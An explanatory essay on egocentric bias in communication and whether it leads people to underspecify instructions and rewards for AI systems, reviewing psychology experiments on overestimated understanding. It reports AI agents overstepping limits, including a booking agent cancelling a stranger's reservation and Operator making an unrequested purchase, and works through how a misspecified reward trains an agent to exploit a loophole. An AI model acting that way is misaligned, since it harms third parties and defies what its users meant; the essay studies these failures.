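# Egocentric bias in giving instructions, and how it can misspecify what AI systems are told to do

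## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

In communication, egocentric bias is the tendency to rely too much on one's own knowledge when judging what another person knows or will understand. Psychologists have studied it mainly between people, where speakers often overestimate how clearly they have expressed themselves. The claim examined here is that the same bias affects people who write instructions or goals for AI systems, so that they leave out conditions that seem obvious to them, wrongly expect the system to supply those conditions, and get behaviour they did not want.

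A case from Australia in August 2026 fits the claim. A man who used an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself through websites and other software, to book fitness classes asked it to move him up a waiting list. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the agent found that the booking system let users cancel each other's reservations, and it used this flaw to remove a stranger from the list. The man presumably took for granted that the agent would use only fair means, as he would have with a human assistant. ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, added in a public notice that the agent could not undo the removal.

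The case illustrates the claim but is weak evidence for it. Neither account records what the man expected the agent to do. ASD also says that poorly enforced boundaries and exploitable software make such actions more likely, and neither has anything to do with how he worded his request.

### Terms for the person giving instructions

Common ground is what speaker and listener both know, and know that they both know. A new hire would not understand two colleagues discussing "the Thursday problem" from a meeting they both attended. People build common ground during a conversation through acknowledgements and clarifying questions. This process can fail unnoticed because speakers easily mistake listeners' silence for agreement, as Abbaschian (2026) points out in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*.

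Egocentric bias leads people to misjudge how much common ground they have. A resident who tells a visitor to turn left "at the old post office", now a café, is using a map that only residents carry. Two narrower terms name particular forms of the error:

- The curse of knowledge is the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when predicting someone who does not know it. In a 1990 study by Newton, which Abbaschian recounts, people who tapped out familiar tunes greatly overestimated how often listeners would name them.
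- The illusion of transparency is the belief that one's intentions are more visible to others than they are. A manager who writes "have a look when you can", and means today, may be surprised on Friday.

Audience design, the skill of fitting what one says to what the particular listener knows and can do, ought to correct for egocentric bias. But a speaker who assumes that the listener already shares most of the background may see no need for it. Linguists call that mistake the common ground fallacy, and *Seeking common ground with a conversational chatbot* (Dombi, Sydorenko and Timpe-Laughlin, 2025) applies the term to talk with machines.

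### Terms for what the machine receives

A specification is anything used to tell an AI system what to do: a prompt (an instruction in ordinary language), a grading rubric, a written set of principles, or a reward function. The specifier is whoever writes it, usually a person but sometimes another AI system.

A reward function is a rule that gives a score to each situation or action, and a learning system trains to maximise its total score. A policy is what the system does in each situation, and the optimal policy earns the highest total. Suppose a developer trains a booking agent and awards one point for every place its client gains on a waiting list. The client is fourth. Watching for cancellations gains one place on average and earns 1 point. Deleting the three people ahead earns 3 points, so deletion is the better policy under this reward function. If the developer also subtracted 10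 points for each stranger removed, deletion would earn 3 − 30 = −27 points, and watching for cancellations would be the better policy.

An instruction is underspecified when it allows several behaviours and the specifier would accept only some of them. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe a developer who builds a travel adviser on a language model. The prompt sets the task and tone and rules out handling bookings, but it does not specify whether the adviser should mention visa rules or warn about the weather. A specification is misspecified when following it as well as possible produces something the specifier did not want. The one-point reward for waiting-list places is misspecified, whereas the man's request at the gym was only underspecified, since an assistant could have satisfied it in ways he would have liked.

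### The overestimation gap

To test whether speakers overestimate, researchers need a prediction and an outcome. The overestimation gap is how often speakers think listeners understood them, minus how often listeners did, in percentage points:

overestimation gap = predicted understanding − actual understanding

Suppose a woman writes 20 instructions for an AI agent and predicts that it will interpret 16 of them (80%) as she means them. It interprets 11 (55%) that way, so her gap is 80 − 55 = 25 percentage points. The gap is negative when a speaker underestimates how often they are understood.

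When the listener is a machine, the gap between predicted and actual successes can mislead in two ways. First, the gap is an average, so a person who predicts 11 successes and gets 11 has a gap of zero even if they expected different ones to succeed. Second, a bad outcome may not come from a misunderstanding. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) sorts 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and counts 56 in which the model did not follow explicit instructions. In 28 of the reports, the user had given the instruction, but it dropped out of the model's working text when software shortened a long session. A study that counts every such failure as "not understood" will overstate the gap.

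### Five links

The claim is really a chain, and it fails if any one link does.

1. Speakers overestimate how well listeners understand them.
2. They do so when the listener is an AI system.
3. Because they overestimate, they leave out things the listener needs.
4. The AI system does not fill the gap as they would have.
5. Nobody notices before the result matters.

Experiments with human listeners have measured the overestimation directly, but the findings may not extend to machines. The linguist Mustajoki, whose work Dombi and colleagues review, argues that the common ground fallacy is less likely when speakers can see from the start that the other party's mental world is very different from theirs. Computers seem to meet that condition, and people do adapt to them in some ways. In a 2019 experiment by Schmader and Horton, also in that review, participants describing images to a computer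 partner focused on literal features of shape.

In the conversations that Dombi and colleagues collected themselves, thirty-two Hungarian speakers talked with a chatbot in English on three consecutive days. The researchers saw both egocentrism, because participants approached the chatbot as if it were human, and cooperation, because participants changed their strategies as they grew familiar with it. But a transcript does not show how well a participant expected the chatbot to understand.

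In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants wrote system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's behaviour, and predicted how strongly the chatbot would show various traits. Their predictions correlated with the measured scores, but participants overestimated the desirable traits and underestimated the undesirable ones. So people do mispredict what their own instructions will produce, but optimism would explain this pattern at least as well as egocentric bias.

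The third link is causal, which makes it hard to show. Someone may be overconfident and still write everything down, out of habit or because an employer's template requires it. Testing the link would require lowering specifiers' expectations of how well the system will understand them and seeing whether they then include more.

AI systems meet some kinds of unstated requirements much more reliably than others. Yang and colleagues withheld requirements from prompts and found that models met 41.1% of the unstated ones almost perfectly. The share was 70.7% for requirements about format but only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning about bad weather. The requirements people forget to mention may well be conditional ones, since these matter only in circumstances the writer is not picturing.

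In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested agents on requests such as "Delete old documents to free up space". A reasonable user making that request would not want the agent to delete active projects or files without a backup. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every unstated requirement in 48.3% of 205 scenarios. This figure does not estimate how often agents fail in daily use, because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, and stronger models have come out since.

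When people talk to each other, they catch many misunderstandings through repair, which means stopping to fix a problem of hearing or understanding. A 2015 survey by Dingemanse and colleagues, cited by Abbaschian, found that this happens about once every 1.4 minutes across twelve languages. Abbaschian's review also describes an experiment by Corti and Gillespie (2016) in which people started fewer repairs when they knew that a machine had produced the words they were answering.

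An AI system may not flag a misunderstanding either. In *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026) asked models that process both images and text to judge whether two people in a dialogue had reached a shared understanding. When given the content of the maps the two were discussing, some models predicted shared understanding too readily, as though information that could be shared already had been. The effect was clearest in one fairly small model, so it may not hold for the strongest systems.

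Coding agents can make unintended changes when they act on unclear instructions without asking for clarification. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents maintenance tasks whose wording left the action, its target or its reach unclear to varying degrees. Across five configurations, agents touched the wrong object or went further than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The researchers had switched off the step in which a user approves each action. It is uncertain how much that step would have caught. The paper cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve 93% of such requests.

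### Other reasons for an incomplete instruction

People often leave things out for reasons other than misjudging the listener, such as saving effort when the listener can work out the rest. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that linguists regard underspecification as a common feature of human language. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that two people often spend less effort in total if the speaker offers a provisional message and asks for confirmation than if the speaker labours over a perfect one. Developers do something similar when they start with a short prompt, watch what goes wrong and add instructions. They correctly expect the first version to fail in places.

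Another reason is that people may not yet know what they want. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* that people often come to an AI system with abstract goals and settle them only by working on the task. One of their examples is a user who asks for help with low productivity without realising that the problem is burnout. Better perspective-taking would not improve that request, because the user does not yet know the missing information. Abbaschian likewise separates unsettled intentions from overestimated common ground, and places unsettled intentions earlier in the process. Abbaschian's evidence includes Levelt's 1983 analysis of 959 self-corrections, in some of which speakers replaced the message itself and not just its wording.

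The third rival explanation is that users hold false beliefs about what the machine can do. Jo and colleagues describe some users who overestimate a fluent system, assuming it can infer goals they never stated, and others who underestimate it, giving generic commands because they do not realise how specific its help could be. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which participants tended to overestimate AI agents' abilities.

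An early shopping agent shows how such a belief could matter. In February 2025, the Washington Post journalist Geoffrey A. Fowler asked OpenAI's agent Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered." He wanted a price comparison, but Operator bought the eggs for $31.43 despite a safety protocol, according to AI Incident Database's *Operator*. A user who left out "but do not buy them" because they relied on that protocol would have been wrong about the product, which is a different mistake from assuming that the agent knew what they knew.

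The evidence for bias is therefore a wrong prediction of being understood, not an omission alone. Suppose one specifier, Ana, leaves six of her ten conditions unstated, expects the system to do 12 of 20 tasks as she wants, and gets 12. Another, Ben, leaves out one condition, expects 19, and gets 15. Although Ana omits far more, her overestimation gap is zero, while Ben's is 20 percentage points. Ana may have a specification problem, but only Ben has a miscalibration, a mismatch between how well he thinks he is doing and how well he is.

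Even Ben's gap may not come from the curse of knowledge, because a false belief about the machine would produce the same number. To separate the two causes, an experimenter could show the same ambiguous instruction to two randomly chosen groups, tell only one group what the writer meant, and ask both which reading the system will pick. Beliefs about the machine should be about equal in the two groups. If the informed group expects the writer's reading more often, the curse of knowledge is present, because knowing what the writer meant has influenced their prediction.

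### Why a gap in a training reward matters more

In a single request, a missing condition causes at most one bad result. That result can be serious, as the gym's other customer found, but the user often sees the problem and rephrases. A prompt inside a product has to work for many users in situations its developer never saw. Yang and colleagues also found that when the underlying model changed, performance was about twice as likely to drop sharply on requirements missing from such prompts.

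A reward function used for training is even more exposed to loopholes, because training searches for whatever the reward permits. The system makes a very large number of attempts, the reward function scores each one, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Suppose the booking agent, which gets one point per place gained, initially deletes all three people ahead of its client in one attempt out of 10,000. A user making one request would almost certainly never see this. Over 100,000 training attempts it happens about ten times, and each time it scores 3 points, while patient waiting scores 1. Training then makes deletion more common, which produces more high-scoring examples to learn from, even if nobody foresaw the loophole.

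The difference is one of degree, since an agent can also search for loopholes while carrying out a single request. Axios describes agents that met a barrier and kept looking for a way around it. But training makes exploiting the loophole a habit, which the finished system carries into every later task. Training also makes the omission harder to notice. A developer who tracks progress by the reward will see the score rise as the deletions spread, because the score leaves out the same condition as the reward.

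## Experiments that compare what speakers predict with what listeners understand

Psychologists have tested whether speakers overestimate how well other people understand them, using tapped tunes, ambiguous sentences, sarcastic e-mails and recordings in a language the listener does not know. In each case, speakers on average predicted more success than they had. The gap ranged from about 5 percentage points to almost 50, so it seems to depend a good deal on what speakers are trying to convey and to whom.

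### Tunes, sentences and e-mails

The best-known of these experiments is the tapping study in Newton's (1990) Stanford dissertation, *The rocky road from actions to intentions*. Tappers chose from a list of 25 familiar songs and predicted that listeners would name about half of the tunes. Listeners named 3 out of 120, or 2.5%.

The gap in Newton's tapping experiment is far larger than in any of the later experiments with speakers, and the task probably accounts for much of the difference. Tapping removes the melody, so the listener hears only knocks, while the tapper can hardly avoid hearing the song in their head. Instructions in words convey much more of what the writer has in mind than taps do. Newton's result shows that the error exists, but it is a poor guide to its size when someone writes a prompt.

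In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (Keysar and Henly, 2002), 40 pairs of people, mostly University of Chicago undergraduates, worked through 16 ambiguous sentences. Twelve had an ambiguous structure, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", where either Angela or the man may have the gun. The other four had an ambiguous word, such as "The typist tried to read the letter without her glasses." The speaker read each sentence aloud and tried to convey one assigned meaning. According to the student newspaper Chicago Maroon, speakers faced their listeners while reading, then turned around so that they could not base their predictions on the listener's expression.

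In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (Ren, Grant and Keysar, 2026), speakers thought that listeners had understood them 72% of the time, but listeners understood 61% of the sentences. 80% of the speakers overestimated how often they were understood, so the gap was not due to a few very overconfident people.

Schonwald reports in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information* that the experimenters told speakers in advance that the sentences were ambiguous, but the speakers still overestimated how well they were understood. They did show some awareness of ambiguity, since they overestimated less on sentences with an ambiguous word than on those with an ambiguous structure. Henly's explanation is that they could see that no intonation would tell a listener which kind of "letter" they meant. Listeners gave little sign of misunderstanding, since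 they were just as confident when they had misunderstood as when they had understood.

In a second experiment, 37 overhearers who knew the intended meaning of each sentence listened to recordings of the speakers and judged whether the original listener had understood. They put the success rate at 56%, slightly below the true figure. If knowing a meaning were enough to make it seem obvious, the overhearers should have been as optimistic as the speakers. They were less optimistic, so the act of speaking must explain part of the gap. The result also suggests that a colleague who knows what a specification is meant to say, but did not write it, might judge its clarity better than the writer can. One experiment with 37 people listening to spoken sentences is weak evidence for this, but the idea is easy to test.

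E-mail removes the tone of voice that these speakers were relying on. In *Egocentrism over e-mail*, Kruger, Epley and colleagues (2005) ran five experiments on whether writers allow for this loss. In the main one, participants tried to convey whether a statement was serious or sarcastic, some by e-mail and others by voice. Both groups expected their partners to judge about 78% of the statements correctly. Partners got about 73% right by voice but only 56% by e-mail, where guessing would have given 50%. The gap between expected and actual accuracy was about 5 points for voice and 22 for e-mail, and it was larger for e-mail because writers made no allowance for the medium.

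In another of the five experiments, writers read their messages aloud before making predictions. Those who read in a tone that clashed with their intended one became less overconfident, although the words had not changed. This fits the idea that a writer "hears" the sarcasm in their own message and assumes the reader will hear it too. But readers also overestimated how well they had understood. As Lau and colleagues point out in *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022), the curse of knowledge explains the readers' error less well, because they did not know what the writers had intended.

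Most prompts are text, so the e-mail experiments are closer to the specifier's situation than any that involve speech. Sarcasm is a special case, though, because it depends almost entirely on tone. An instruction such as "Do not delete files changed this month" means much the same in any tone. If its writer overestimates how well it will work, the more likely reason is that they left something out, such as whether renaming a file counts as changing it.

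### Friends, spouses and strangers

Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) argued in *The closeness-communication bias* that people misjudge friends more than strangers, even though they know friends better. In their account, people know that a stranger sees things differently and keep track of the difference, but with a friend they relax and rely on their own point of view.

In their first experiment, which tested listeners, a "director" told an "addressee" which objects to move in a grid of 16 slots, five of which the director could not see into. The addressee might see a computer mouse and, in a hidden slot, a toy mouse. Because the director could not see the toy, "the mouse" could only mean the computer mouse, and the experimenter had explained this beforehand. Each of the 48 directors took part once with a friend and once with a stranger. Addressees looked at the hidden object about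 equally often with friends (63%) and strangers (65%), but they were slower to correct themselves with friends, and they grabbed the wrong object in 24% of trials with a friend and 15% with a stranger.

In two further experiments, speakers predicted how well listeners would understand them. The first used 60 students in well-acquainted pairs, and the second used 24 married couples. Two pairs at a time sat in a circle facing outwards. Each speaker read out ten phrases that could each have four meanings. For example, "What have you been up to?" could express annoyance that someone was late, ordinary interest, suspicion of an affair, or a playful guess that the other person was planning a surprise. The three listeners each chose the meaning they thought the speaker intended, and the speaker guessed how many of the ten each listener had got right.

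Speakers overestimated how well listeners would understand them, and they did so more with friends and spouses than with strangers. The students expected their friends to do much better than strangers, but friends did only slightly better, a difference that chance could explain. Among the married couples, who had been together for an average of 14.4 years, spouses did not do detectably better than strangers. Yet speakers rated their confidence that they had been clear at 6.27 out of 10 for spouses and 5.00 for strangers. Neither the speakers' confidence nor the listeners' was correlated with accuracy.

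The couples' result suggests that speakers expected closeness to help more than it did, but it does not establish that spouses understand each other no better than strangers do. Savitsky and colleagues analysed the data by session, and with only 12 sessions they could easily have missed a modest advantage. They also say that closeness may help in ways the task did not allow, for example by making people comfortable enough to ask what the other meant. An earlier experiment that they cite, by Van Boven and colleagues (2000), also found that closeness increased overestimation, and it did not depend on existing friendships. Groups that had done a friendship-building exercise overestimated their ability to communicate covertly more than groups of strangers did.

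For AI systems, the result implies two opposing effects. A system that seems alien should make people more careful, as a stranger does. But someone who has worked with the same assistant every day for a year, and finds that it usually understands them, may treat it more like a spouse. The experiments with people don't show which effect is stronger.

### Listeners who do not know the language

Lau and colleagues tested speakers' predictions about a listener who was about as obviously different from them as a human can be. They recruited 240 native speakers of Mandarin Chinese, in 120 pairs, nearly all in Beijing. Speaker and listener sat back to back. The speaker said 12 ambiguous phrases, adapted from the ones used with the married couples, and tried to convey one of four meanings, chosen at random. Both had an incentive to succeed. After each phrase, the speaker answered two yes-or-no questions,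 whether the Chinese listener had understood and whether someone who knew no Chinese would pick the right meaning from a recording.

The researchers then found 120 such people, all native English speakers from the United States, and matched each one with a Chinese speaker. The Americans heard the recordings and read the phrases and the four possible meanings in English. They therefore knew what the words meant, but had to work out the speaker's intention from the sound alone.

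When speakers and listeners shared a language, speakers thought they had succeeded 70% of the time, but listeners chose the right meaning 44% of the time, a gap of 26 points. With American listeners, who didn't share the language, speakers predicted 50% and the actual figure was 35%, a gap of 15 points. Speakers took the difference in language into account by lowering their predictions 20 points, more than the 9-point fall in actual understanding. They still overestimated because their predictions for listeners who shared their language were so high.

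This gives some support to Mustajoki's suggestion that people are less likely to assume common ground when the other person is plainly different from them. The gap shrank, just as it was smaller between strangers than between spouses, but it remained even though the speakers knew that the listeners would not understand a word.

Listeners overestimated their own understanding by even more. The Chinese listeners believed they had chosen correctly 85% of the time, but the actual figure was 44%. The Americans believed they had done so 65% of the time, but the actual figure was 35%. This matters because speakers often depend on listeners to tell them when something has gone wrong. When the two people shared a language, both believed that a phrase had succeeded 61% of the time, and they were wrong in 48% of those cases, so about 29% of all their phrases failed without either person suspecting it.

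Confidence was only weakly related to accuracy. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the average correlation between the two was 0.23 for Chinese speakers, 0.17 for Chinese listeners, 0.15 for the Americans' own confidence, and 0.09 for the speakers' confidence in the Americans. A speaker who repeated only the phrases they felt unsure about would have repeated many that listeners had understood and skipped many that they had not.

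### How much of the gap could be guesswork

The gaps are hard to compare across experiments, partly because some tasks were much easier to guess than others.

| What the speaker tried to convey | Predicted | Actual | Gap in points | Right by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tapped tune | 50% | 2.5% | 47.5 | Close to 0% |
| An ambiguous sentence, face to face | 72% | 61% | 11 | About 50% |
| Sarcasm or seriousness, by voice | 78% | 73% | 5 | 50% |
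| Sarcasm or seriousness, by e-mail | 78% | 56% | 22 | 50% |
| One of four meanings, shared language | 70% | 44% | 26 | 25% |
| One of four meanings, no shared language | 50% | 35% | 15 | 25% |

The 15-point gap in the last row could be a result of guessing. A speaker who had no idea whether an American would understand, and answered "yes" or "no" at random, would say "yes" to about half of the phrases. That matches the 50% that Lau and colleagues observed, so they would have recorded the same gap even if speakers had no belief either way. The 50% average does not prove that speakers were guessing, but the possibility makes the study's most striking finding its least secure.

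The same objection weakens the other results much less. If speakers with a shared language had answered at random, they would also have predicted 50%, and the gap would have been 6 points instead of 26. Keysar and Henly's speakers predicted that listeners would understand them 72% of the time, and listeners did so 61% of the time. Random answers would have lowered that prediction towards 50% and made the speakers look too pessimistic.

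A more general problem is that when people estimate their performance with some error, they tend to overestimate on hard tasks and underestimate on easy ones, because errors have more room to go in one direction than the other. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that this is consistent with their results for 259 native Spanish speakers who listened to recordings in Spanish. These listeners believed they had identified 89% of the intended meanings but had identified 42%. Their estimates could be too high by up to 58 percentage points, but too low by only 17 before reaching the 25% that guessing would achieve. Newton's tune-naming task was harder still, so the same effect may have inflated its very large gap between predicted and actual success.

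The main experiments by Ren and colleagues show that task difficulty cannot fully explain the overestimation, at least for listeners. The researchers played recordings to 116 Italians who knew neither Spanish nor Chinese. Those who heard Spanish, a close relative of Italian, thought they had understood 80% of the speaker's intentions but had understood 40%. Those who heard a dialect of Chinese from northern Jiangsu thought they had understood 54% but had understood 26%. Listeners therefore overestimated by 40 points on Spanish and 28 on Chinese, even though Spanish was easier for them. If difficulty were driving the error, the overestimate should have been larger for Chinese.

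The team then tested 296 native speakers of Mandarin, which is closer to the Jiangsu dialect than to Spanish. They overestimated their accuracy by 53 points on the dialect and 45 on Spanish, although they were about equally accurate on both. Familiar words seem to have made listeners feel that they knew what the speaker intended, when they knew only what the words meant. A fluent chatbot reply could have a similar effect on a reader, but this experiment used human speakers and did not involve speakers' predictions.

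The replications are encouraging but not fully independent. Lau and colleagues repeated the basic finding of 2002 with three times as many pairs, in another language, and registered their plan before collecting the data. Ren and colleagues also registered their plans in advance, and their listeners in three countries' languages overestimated as the Chinese and American listeners had. But Keysar is an author of all four of these speech studies, including the one on friends and spouses, and the later ones reuse its materials. Their agreement is therefore less reassuring than agreement among rival laboratories would be. The result with the informed overhearers most needs repeating, because the explanation of the effect depends on it and none of the later three studies included such a group.

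### Agreement about what words mean

In all of these experiments, the speaker and listener at least agreed on the list of possible meanings, but outside the laboratory they may not. Two people can use the same word, each with a clear idea of what it covers, and never discover that their ideas differ.

Marti and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, found that people differ considerably in what they mean by common nouns, such as the names of animals, and wrongly expect others to share their meaning. In *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008) found that people also overestimate how much others agree with them about whether a contract term covers a particular event. Contracts are a useful comparison because, like specifications, they are supposed to settle in advance what will count.

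A misjudgement of this kind would be especially hard for the person writing the instruction to catch. For example, a company might tell an AI agent to close "inactive" customer accounts. The manager who wrote the instruction means accounts with no purchases for two years, but a colleague would include any account with no logins for six months. Neither would notice the ambiguity, because each sees only one sensible meaning. Rereading the instruction carefully would not help, but asking several people to sort the same twenty accounts probably would.

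### Supplied sentences and silent listeners

The most obvious complaint about the speech experiments is that they are artificial. The researchers chose sentences because they were ambiguous and did not let the speakers reword them. Anyone who wanted to tell a listener that the man had the gun would say "Angela shot the man who had the gun." Lau and colleagues themselves cite evidence that speakers actively try to avoid ambiguity.

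Keysar and Henly replied, according to the Chicago Maroon, that people would overestimate even more with sentences of their own, because the participants knew that every sentence was ambiguous, whereas people hardly notice ambiguity in ordinary life. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment does not test it. Without a warning about ambiguity, speakers might predict that they will be understood more often, but choosing their own words might also make them easier to understand. If the second effect were larger, they would overestimate less.

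The experiments also removed context. In a comment on Language Log's *Illusions of understanding*, which discusses the paper by Lau and colleagues, Bob Ladd observed that listeners had only tone of voice, speech rate and similar cues to go on. A husband who hears "What have you been up to?" half an hour after he was due home can tell what is meant without relying on intonation. The experiment assigned meanings at random, and listeners knew this, so they could not use the situation to infer the likely meaning. Another commenter, Jonathan Smith, suggested that people may judge their success more accurately in realistic encounters, particularly face to face. If so, the gap between predicted and actual understanding is smaller in everyday conversation than in the experiments.

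A different limitation matters more for the claim about AI systems. Speakers who have to read out a fixed sentence cannot leave anything out, so the experiments bear on the first link in the chain but not on the third, that overestimating how well they will be understood leads people to leave things out.

In most of the experiments, listeners also could not ask questions. Lau and colleagues argue that their results apply directly to communication without replies, such as notes, letters, voicemails and lectures, and only tentatively to conversation. By that standard, a reward function or a prompt inside a finished product is close to the experimental situation, because the writer is usually absent when the system acts on it, while a chat in which the user reads and corrects each answer is further from it.

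Feedback can also fail, as an anecdote in the same paper shows. A man named Y. Bassok phoned a travel agent, who asked for his first initial and surname. He said "Y", which she heard as "why", so she explained that she needed it for the reservation. He then spelled out his surname, ending in "O, K". The agent heard those two letters as confirmation and replied "OK", which sounded like confirmation to him. She sent him a ticket for Y. Bass.

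### Hospital hand-offs

A study in a children's hospital avoids several of these problems, because the speakers chose their own words, cared about the outcome and could answer questions. When a shift ends, the departing doctor tells the incoming one about each patient. Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010), in *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, interviewed first-year doctors (interns) at the University of Chicago after these conversations. They asked the departing intern to predict what information the incoming intern would list as important for each patient, then asked the incoming intern for the actual list. The 52 interviews covered 72 patients.

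For 60% of patients, the incoming intern did not report the piece of information that the departing intern thought most important, although the departing intern believed they had communicated it. The two also disagreed about the reasons behind 60% of the items, such as why a patient was taking a particular drug. Yet both rated the hand-offs highly.

Conditions were better than in many hospitals. According to UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010), the interns talked for 10 to 15 minutes in a dedicated room while more experienced doctors supervised. They could also consult their written hand-off notes during the interviews, so forgetting is a less likely explanation.

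The 60% figure may include cases in which the incoming intern understood the point but ranked it lower. An intern might have heard that a child's blood test was due back that evening, for example, but considered three other facts more important. The researchers would count that as a failure to communicate the point. The two doctors would have disagreed about priorities without knowing it, but the incoming intern need not have missed the blood test. The interviewers also required the departing interns to make predictions, and the interns may have been unsure of them. The study is good evidence that the error persists in live conversation, even among people with a strong reason to avoid it. It is weaker evidence about how often patients were at risk, partly because it covered one hospital and the researchers completed only 59% of the eligible interviews.

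Incoming interns reported 65% of the tasks to be done and 69% of the advice about what might happen and how to respond, but only 38% of the items that were simply knowledge about the patient. A prompt that consists of tasks and if-then rules may therefore work better than one that describes the background and leaves the reader to infer what to do. But the outgoing interns had said these items aloud, and neither kind of prompt can convey a condition that its writer never thinks to mention.

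## Experiments on why speakers overestimate, and what the causes predict

People overestimate how well others understand them, and the conditions they leave out of an instruction probably depend on why. If they start from their own point of view and correct for it too little, they are likely to leave out whatever is obvious to them, whether or not the listener knows it. If they are saving effort, they are likely to leave out whatever they expect the listener to work out. Both explanations have experimental support, and the same person may well do both in one paragraph of instructions.

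### Starting from one's own view

Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004), in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, describe step by step how a person's own view could distort their judgement of someone else's. They borrowed the idea of anchoring and adjustment from research on how people estimate uncertain quantities. In their account, someone judging how a thing will look to another person does the following:

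1. Start from how it looks to oneself. This is the anchor.
2. Move a short way from the anchor, to allow for a difference between oneself and the other person.
3. Check whether the new estimate is plausible.
4. If it is, stop. If not, move again.

Speakers overestimate because they start from their own interpretation and stop adjusting too early. Suppose a manager tells staff to close "inactive" accounts and estimates how many of 100 employees will understand the word as she does. She would find any answer from 50 to 85 plausible. She starts near 100, because only one meaning occurs to her, and adjusts downwards until she reaches 85, the first plausible number. Her estimate is 17.5 above the middle of her plausible range, which is 67.5.

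Epley and colleagues tested the stopping rule with 78 Harvard students. Each student read background stories that made ambiguous e-mails look either sincere or sarcastic, then imagined 100 people reading the e-mails without the stories. Some students estimated how many of the 100 would find an e-mail sincere, and others gave the lowest and highest figures they considered plausible. When the story suggested sarcasm, the plausible range was 59% to 73%, and the average estimate was 61%. When it suggested sincerity, the range was 64% to 78%, and the average estimate was 78%. Both estimates were at or near the end of the range closest to the students' own reading. If students had averaged the two points of view and given their own too much weight, the estimates should have been nearer the middle.

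The account fits less well for students who had only three seconds to answer. After a story suggesting sarcasm, their average estimate was 44%, far below the 59% to 73% that other hurried students called plausible, so they cannot have been stopping at the edge of that range. Epley and colleagues suggest that people naming a range never consider such extreme figures. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

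Time and money both reduced the bias. In another experiment, 96 students heard answering-machine messages, such as one in which a man called Tom tells a friend how "hilarious" a comedian was. The students knew whether Tom had loved or hated the show, but the friend did not. Students given three seconds to answer expected the friend to hear sarcasm in 66% of messages about bad experiences and 28% of messages about good ones. That 38-point difference came entirely from information the friend lacked. Among students told to take their time, the figures were 50% and 45%, a difference that chance could explain.

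A taste test had a similar result. People who knew which cup held Coke and which held Pepsi guessed that 65% of uninformed tasters could tell which was which. When the most accurate guesser stood to win a $50 gift certificate, the average guess fell to 54%, close to the 50% that uninformed tasters had scored in an earlier test.

These encouraging results may not fully apply to people who write specifications slowly and care about the outcome. Participants knew exactly what the other person lacked, namely the story or the names of the drinks, but someone writing a specification seldom has a list of what the system doesn't know. Extra time helps people correct for a difference they are aware of, and may do much less to help them discover one.

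Ambiguity is hard to discover partly because knowing one meaning makes the alternatives seem less sensible. *Language Users as Problem Solvers* (1998) describes an experiment by Keysar and Bly with English idioms that have fallen out of use. Some participants learned that "the goose hangs high" means the future is very promising, its original meaning, while others learned that it means the future is gloomy. Both groups thought the meaning they had learned made more sense.

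Horton and Keysar (1996), in *When do speakers take into account common ground?*, studied people producing their own descriptions, whereas Epley's participants judged messages that someone else had composed. In an example from the University of Edinburgh's *Common Ground*, a speaker who sees a large triangle and a small one should say "the big triangle" if the listener can see both, but only "the triangle" if the listener cannot see the small one. Speakers took account of what the listener could see when they had unlimited time, but did not do so reliably under time pressure. Horton and Keysar concluded that speakers plan a description from their own point of view and then check it against common ground, and that they may not finish the check when rushed.

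The speakers' mistake in that experiment was to add an unnecessary word. When people start from their own view, they say what their own situation calls for, which is sometimes more than the listener needs. This leads them to leave out needed information only when the listener's situation calls for more than their own does.

### The director task

Much of the argument about egocentrism concerns listeners and centres on the director task, the game with a partly hidden grid that Savitsky and colleagues used to compare friends with strangers. In an earlier study, *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000) tracked the eyes of 20 addressees as they played it. In one grid, the addressee could see three candles, but the director could not see the smallest. When the director said "the small candle", he had to mean the smaller of the two he could see.

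Addressees nevertheless looked at the hidden candle, and at similar objects in other grids. They looked at the hidden slot 1.01 times per trial on average, compared with 0.65 times when it held something irrelevant, such as a toy monkey. They also took longer to settle on the right object, a median of 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. They reached for the hidden object in 23% of trials, and in most of those they picked it up and moved it, but they never reached for the irrelevant objects.

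The researchers ran the task again with 40 addressees who put the objects in the hidden slots themselves, to rule out the possibility that the earlier addressees had lost track of what the director could see. These addressees still reached for the hidden object in 20% of trials.

Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003), in *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, concluded that adults do not reliably use their theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, when interpreting what people do. In one of their experiments, some addressees thought the director was mistaken about what a hidden object was, and others thought the director did not know what it was. Barr, Sirniö and colleagues (2025), in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real-time language comprehension*, report that addressees made egocentric errors in both situations, with no evidence of a difference.

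### Evidence that people use common ground from the start

Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus (2008) reached a different conclusion with a similar game in *The role of perspective in identifying domains of reference*. Their displays held, for example, a big duck, a small duck, a big box and a small box. People mostly use a word like "big" to distinguish two things of the same kind, so a listener who hears "pick up the big..." cannot yet tell whether the next word will be "duck" or "box". But if the speaker cannot see the small box, she has no reason to call the other box "big", so a listener who takes her view into account can choose the duck before she says "duck".

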